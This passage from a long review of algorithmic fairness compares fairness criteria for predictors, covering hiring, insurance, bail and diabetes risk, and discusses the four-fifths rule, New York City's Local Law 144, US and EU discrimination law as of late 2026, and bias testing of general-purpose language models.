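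Makhlouf and colleagues recommend independence when the recorded outcomes are unreliable, so the two guides can recommend different criteria for the same predictor. Theirs has thirteen considerations and puts more emphasis on the information a predictor uses. It covers variables that justify a difference between groups, and it recommends causal criteria, including those of Kilbertus and colleagues, for claims that an employer deliberately used a sensitive attribute. Their companion guide ranks causal criteria by how hard they are to apply. But most routes through the main guide's diagram still end in a comparison of error rates, and Makhlouf and colleagues warn against following the diagram too rigidly.

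In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) objects that such diagrams leave the moral choices to the user. A bank that wants to help a disadvantaged group might use one, choose independence, and end up giving the group more loans it can't repay. Buijsman instead starts from the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice. For access to jobs and education, he recommends equal selection rates, usually among people who are alike in relevant respects. For most other decisions, he recommends whatever leaves the worst-off people best off, starting with the error that harms them most. For loans, that error is a false positive, which predicts repayment by someone who then defaults. For medical diagnosis, it is a false negative, which misses an illness.

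Buijsman's advice on hiring fits the résumé program well, but his shortcut for medicine fails in the diabetes case. Equalizing false negative rates there means missing more Asian patients, which his underlying principle would presumably forbid if they were among the worst off. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) adds that he doesn't defend the choice of Rawls beyond mentioning Rawls's influence. Buijsman also says little about the features a predictor uses. He considers causal criteria a natural fit for equality of opportunity but doubts that accurate causal models will be available.

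### Insurance pricing

A criterion can also be worked out for a whole industry. Joachim Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, argues that sufficiency suits insurance pricing and that independence and separation don't.

An invented example shows the appeal of this view. People who drive little have a 4% chance of making a $10,000 claim in a year, and people who drive a lot have a 6% chance. The insurer charges each driver the expected cost, $400 or $600. If 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 drive little, the average premiums are $440 and $520, so independence fails. Separation also fails. Avoiding an accident is partly luck, so even among drivers who made no claim, the average premiums differ, at about $439 and $519. Sufficiency holds because, in both groups, drivers who pay $400 cost the insurer $400 on average and those who pay $600 cost it $600.

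But sufficiency would also hold if the insurer ignored how much people drive and charged everyone their group's average, $440 or $520, just as the bank scored everybody at their group's base rate. The thesis gives a good reason to prefer sufficiency to the other two criteria in insurance, but an insurer has to decide separately whether it may set prices by group.

### Who chooses

Letting people choose a criterion for each case invites metric shopping, in which a developer looks for a measure that its product passes and presents that measure as the right one. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that most models are fair by some definitions and unfair by others, and that people can adjust thresholds to get the result they want. For example, the vendor of the résumé program that selects only men could truthfully advertise that its scores are calibrated for both sexes.

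Requiring one criterion everywhere would prevent less cheating than it seems to. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a prejudiced employer could satisfy independence by deliberately hiring carelessly from one group. A developer can also choose whichever outcome, threshold or set of groups suits it. Cheating is harder if the developer must publish its graph, its sorting of the features and its criterion before testing, and then report the results for the criteria it rejected. Someone outside the company also needs the power to reject the developer's reasons for these choices.

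That could include people the system affects. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no training in AI to devise their own fairness tests for a model that predicts whether someone is a good credit risk. Participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight existing fairness measures and helped them turn their ideas into tests that a computer could run, with limits on how much unfairness was acceptable.

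The participants produced many criteria, covering both the model's results and how it reached them. One participant wanted to know how often the model recognized good borrowers among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. The researchers' software also let people require that gender contribute nothing to the score, or that being a foreign worker matter less than credit history. Participants formed their ideas of fairness as they considered the model's features, which supports Baer and colleagues' emphasis on information.

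The study shows that people without technical training can help write criteria, given enough support; sessions averaged about 95 minutes. But the participants were recruited through one university, and the model did not affect their own credit. Eighteen people with different criteria also need a way to reach a decision. And a rule that seems fair in the abstract can harm the people it is meant to protect, as ignoring ethnicity does in the diabetes calculator. Participants should therefore see who gains and loses under a rule before they choose it.

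### The predictor and the organisation

Narayanan's more basic objection is that we should judge the whole organisation that makes a decision instead of the predictor it uses. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, both groups saw similar gains. Testing the scores alone would not have revealed this disparity.

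A hiring tool can satisfy independence and separation without predicting job performance, as a program that chose applicants by tossing a coin would. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers added a bookshelf to the background. Employers also use these tools mainly for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls mostly on poorer people, a disparity that comparing groups of applicants for a single job can't show.

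These are good reasons to take the first two steps seriously, since a team that examines the decision and the outcome should find out whether the tool works and whether anyone ought to use it. But they don't show that the predictor is the wrong thing to examine. Adding ethnicity to the diabetes calculator changes which patients get a test, even if nothing else about the clinic changes. Coots and colleagues found that the benefit is only about $1.50 per patient by comparing two predictors, so if Narayanan cited that figure in reply, he would be relying on a study of the predictor.

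He also doubts that people can settle their values in advance, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom's argument that officials learn what they value by choosing between actual policies. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give an example that supports this. In their simulation, a city with a fixed budget pays for rides to court, and black residents tend to live farther away. If the city maximizes attendance, 730 more people get to court and about 30% of the rides go to black residents. If half the rides must go to black residents, the number of additional people who get to court falls to 710. Few officials could say beforehand how many court appearances they would give up for an equal split, but many could choose between these two plans.

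A team may therefore need to change its criterion after seeing the results. Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish this from metric shopping, so the team should keep its original choice on record and explain what it learned that justified the change.

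## Fixed measures in law, and models with no single use

Lawmakers can fix the fairness measure in advance to limit metric shopping, the practice of choosing whichever measure gives the most favorable result. An employer can then check its own figures before a regulator does, and the regulator can compare employers without seeing any vendor's code.

### The four-fifths rule

Four American federal agencies adopted the best-known fixed measure in 1978, as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

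Suppose the invented university's two departments were filling jobs instead of student places. They selected 52% of group 1 and 28% of group 2, so the ratio is 28/52, or 0.54, far below 0.8. Within each department, however, both groups had the same selection rate, so the ratio is 1. The Guidelines apply to the whole selection process for a job, so the employer has adverse impact to explain only if the posts in both departments count as one job. Even with a fixed formula, somebody has to decide which applicants to group together, and this is close to deciding whether the choice of department is an acceptable explanation for the overall gap.

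The ratio also depends on how competitive the job is. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 0.5, although the gap is only one percentage point. If it hires 98% and 90%, the ratio is 0.92, although the second group is five times as likely to be rejected. Chance also affects the ratio. In the earlier example of 50 male and 50 female applicants with equal chances, it falls below 0.8 about a quarter of the time.

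The Guidelines allow for some of this. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive brought in unusual applicants. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can still defend it by validating it, for instance with data showing that it predicts job performance.

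### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 relies more on the figures themselves. Since July 2023, employers who use automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotions in the city have had to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The impact ratio is calculated as in the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.54 must publish it but may keep using the tool, unless another law forbids that.

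Comparing combinations of sex and race is an improvement because it can reveal disparities that comparing each separately misses. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 black men, 40 of 100 black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women. The selection rate is 50% for each sex and each race, so the ratio between the sexes and the ratio between the races are both 1. But the ratio of black women's selection rate to black men's is 0.67.

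Many tools give scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the city's proposed measures, argues that they miss differences elsewhere in the distribution and so underestimate bias. If two groups of 100 applicants each have half their members above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if the 20 highest scorers all belong to group 1. An employer who interviews only those 20 would see nobody from group 2.

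A fixed formula leaves other choices open. An auditor may leave out some historical data if the audit discloses this, and the rules don't specify whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits done under the law in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* and identified data reliability and demographic coverage among the main difficulties. They work for an auditing firm that built compliance software, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but both difficulties would affect any test based on group rates.

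*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, is the most informative study of compliance. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean that most tools treat groups about equally, or that employers with worse figures decided that the law didn't apply to them. This discretion over whether to report makes a fixed measure less useful for comparing employers.

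### Tests that ask for a justification

American employment law doesn't decide cases by a ratio alone. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required applicants to have a high school diploma or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded a larger share of black applicants than of white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that the company had violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

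Congress later wrote this approach into the statute. A claim now has three stages:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

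The first stage concerns outputs, while the other two depend on the job and on what the employer's information reveals about applicants. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), thinks the approach suits software well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she writes that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

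European law is even less like a formula. An apparently neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) reviewed European and national judgments and found no uniform test that a developer could build into a system. Courts decide case by case which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, how large a gap is too large and what evidence to admit. Wachter and colleagues argue that this flexibility is deliberate, so automating the law's protection may be impossible.

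They still recommend that developers routinely report conditional demographic disparity, so that courts have consistent evidence to interpret. Demographic disparity compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted. In the two-department example, group 2 makes up 60% of those rejected and 35% of those accepted, a disparity of 25 percentage points. The conditional version repeats the comparison among similar people. Within the first department, group 2 makes up 20% of both those rejected and those accepted, and within the second it makes up 80% of both, so the disparity disappears. A judge given both results would still have to decide whether it is legitimate to condition on department.

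*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that judges, like computer scientists, often leave their moral assumptions implicit. This is a drawback of contextual judgement, because a developer can't easily predict a ruling that rests on unstated assumptions, and a losing party can't easily challenge them. A published formula avoids some of this uncertainty, even if it is a poor formula.

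### The American rules in December 2026

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, though the statute is unchanged. The leading document is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion issued on 9 June by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers towards decisions based on race.

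The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this broke the law because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one kind of study.

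Its remedy is to make the second stage much easier for employers, who would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures would count as job-related unless somebody showed otherwise. The worry about pressure on employers is reasonable, because the easiest way to raise a ratio is often to change who gets selected instead of improving the test. But the remedy goes well beyond that worry. Vendors of hiring tools already avoid letting independent researchers check whether their products predict performance, and under this reading of the law they would have little reason to change.

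Agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules on 31 July but kept the requirement that selection be job-related. On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring. It also plans to rescind its own interpretation of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described that proposal as under White House review in October, and the National Law Review reported target dates of November for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. The EEOC had not announced a final vote by early December.

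Rescinding the Guidelines wouldn't end disparate-impact claims. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers' liability will outlast the Guidelines. The Guidelines' legal force was always limited, because Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

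A lack of data may become a bigger obstacle than legal doctrine. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting the reports in which employers give the demographic make-up of their workforce. A dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, defended the data as useful for disparate-impact analyses and validation studies, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The reports don't contain selection rates, so nobody could calculate an impact ratio from them alone. But the Guidelines also call for employers to keep records of whom they select, by race and sex. Without the reports and the Guidelines, fewer people could tell when a ratio had fallen below 0.8.

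### The European rules in December 2026

The European Union is making it easier to use such data. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to check their data for bias and correct any they find, but sets no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the EU has adopted and published amendments that keep the Act's basic approach and change several deadlines. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, originally due in August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

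The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and include a new Article 4a on sensitive data such as ethnicity. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work. The provider must also limit reuse, secure the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. This permission now extends beyond high-risk systems to the providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A European company therefore has a clearer legal basis for comparing groups, though much of its duty to look for bias hasn't taken effect yet.

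### Models that serve every purpose

These rules mostly apply to particular uses, such as hiring, but a large language model has no single use. The same chatbot may rank job applicants and explain a patient's risk of diabetes. It should ignore sex when ranking applicants, but may need to consider ethnicity when explaining the risk of diabetes.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) examined the main technical definitions of fairness in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* and concluded that each either doesn't extend logically to general-purpose models or can't be achieved in practice. One of these definitions, fairness through unawareness, requires that a model not use group membership explicitly. A bank can at least delete the column that records race, but ordinary text reveals group membership through names, pronouns, dialects and stories. Removing all of these would ruin the text, and the model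 would then give worse answers to people whose sex or ethnicity matters to their question.

Group criteria such as independence and separation are hard to apply to a model with no single use, because they need a defined population, a prediction and, for separation, an outcome. A wedding speech written by a model has no outcome Y to record and no obvious prediction R. Even for tasks that have both, testing 50 uses in 20 populations for 10 sensitive attributes would take 10,000 tests, not counting those for people who belong to several groups. A model that passed in one population could still fail in another with different base rates.

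Another approach is to train a model on a representation of the data that contains no information about group membership, so that anything built on it will be fair. Removing that information is already hard for a table of loan applicants. For a general-purpose model, it would also erase information that some tasks need.

A developer also cannot ensure that a larger system is fair by making each part fair. Suppose a company uses one model to mark a written test and another to assess interviews, and hires only people who pass both. Each model passes half of each group. In group 1 the same people pass both stages, while in group 2 everyone who passes one stage fails the other. The company therefore hires half of group 1 and nobody from group 2, although each model satisfies independence.

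The word "impossibility" is stronger than the argument supports. These difficulties rule out a guarantee that a model is fair in every use, but they don't prevent anyone from assessing its fairness in a particular use. When an employer asks a model to score a stack of résumés, there is a population, a prediction and a set of features, so the usual criteria apply. Yu and colleagues' audit of résumé screening assessed eight models this way. The argument is therefore good support for case-specific criteria, but a much weaker reason to give up on measuring fairness.

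Anthis, Lum and colleagues recommend more evaluation. They want tests designed for specific contexts, standards for what developers are responsible for, and repeated evaluation in which affected people take part and AI helps with the volume of work. Responsibility is hard to assign because the developer doesn't know what a hospital in another country will use the model for, and the hospital, which knows its patients, can't inspect the training data. Developers could reasonably be required to publish their general tests and give customers enough access to run their own.

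### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

General tests of language models often change a person's race or sex in a question and check whether the answer changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a model can do well on such tests by ignoring differences that matter. For example, an accurate account of American conscription law has to distinguish men from women. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, so a model that moderates insults shouldn't necessarily treat the two alike.

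They sort tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests have factual answers, as with conscription. Normative tests depend on values, as with the insults. Correlation tests measure only whether a model associates a group with something, such as women with nursing. The remedy depends on the kind of test. A wrong answer about the law needs correcting, but when a judgement about harm is disputed, somebody has to say which values the model should follow. An association could be a harmful stereotype or an accurate statistic, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

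Wang and colleagues built eight sets of descriptive and normative questions, 16,000 in all, and gave them to ten models. The right answer sometimes requires distinguishing between groups and sometimes requires treating them alike. Both kinds of question are necessary, because a model that always drew a distinction would look perfect if it were tested only on the first kind.

Existing tests don't measure difference awareness. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on established tests that reward equal treatment, but did much worse when the right answer required distinguishing between groups. Common ways of reducing bias could also backfire. For example, telling a model to be unbiased can lead it to treat groups alike where it shouldn't. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but training a model only to pass the older tests would still reward it for ignoring group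 membership.

Somebody had to decide which distinctions are right in the normative questions, so people who reject those values could reject the scores. A high score shows that a model agrees with the people who wrote the answers, which is useful to know only if they have published their reasons.

Tests may also cover the wrong cases. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits, like the laws, concentrate on consequential decisions such as hiring and child protection. It instead samples everyday activities and compares the size of the disparities with people's views about which cases deserve attention. This comparison matters for fixed limits, because a limit on the size of a disparity will find the most troubling cases only if people are most troubled by large disparities.

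### A fixed trigger and a case-specific decision

One compromise is to let a fixed measure trigger an investigation and leave the decision to a case-specific inquiry. The 1978 Guidelines already work roughly this way, and Wachter and colleagues propose something similar for Europe. This works well for Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, in which an insurer and a bank each give a positive prediction to 92% of group 1 and 8% of group −1. The ratio of these rates is 0.09, so both have to justify their predictions. The bank can point to income and its link with repayment, while the insurer has to admit that it profiles drivers by group.

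But some unfair systems would never trigger an investigation. The imaginary department that tossed a coin to decide which sex to admit has a ratio of 1. So does any employer whose decisions contain two unfair effects that happen to cancel out. In the invented diabetes example, the calculator that ignored ethnicity recommended no tests for anyone, so testing rates were equal but 20 Asian patients went undiagnosed. A health regulator would do better to use calibration within each group as its trigger. The fixed measure may therefore have to vary between sectors. Companies in the same sector would still share one measure, so none could choose the measure that suits it. Passing should never protect a company from complaints supported by other evidence.

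The inquiry can also fail, as the résumé program shows. Using an applicant's sex openly would be intentional discrimination, so suppose the program infers it from names and hobbies and again selects only men with experience. The ratio is 0, so the employer has to justify the program. It compares the program's selections with managers' ratings of its 2,000 past employees, but the managers underrated women. Of the people the program would choose, 74% had high ratings, compared with 32% of everybody else, so the biased ratings appear to strongly validate the program.

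A rejected woman could propose selecting on experience alone, which would include women and men equally. Her alternative looks worse when judged by the ratings, since only 62% of the people it selects had high ratings, but it is exactly as good when judged by actual performance, at 80%. She can prove this only if someone has measured performance in another way, and the three legal stages don't help her find that evidence if the employer never collected it.

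How much the trigger helps her depends on how strict the resulting inquiry is. For the same ratio of 0, the 1978 Guidelines would require the employer to produce a validation study, which she could inspect and challenge. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the employer could say, without having to show its evidence, that a program trained on managers' ratings rationally serves its business, and she would have to prove that her alternative works just as well.
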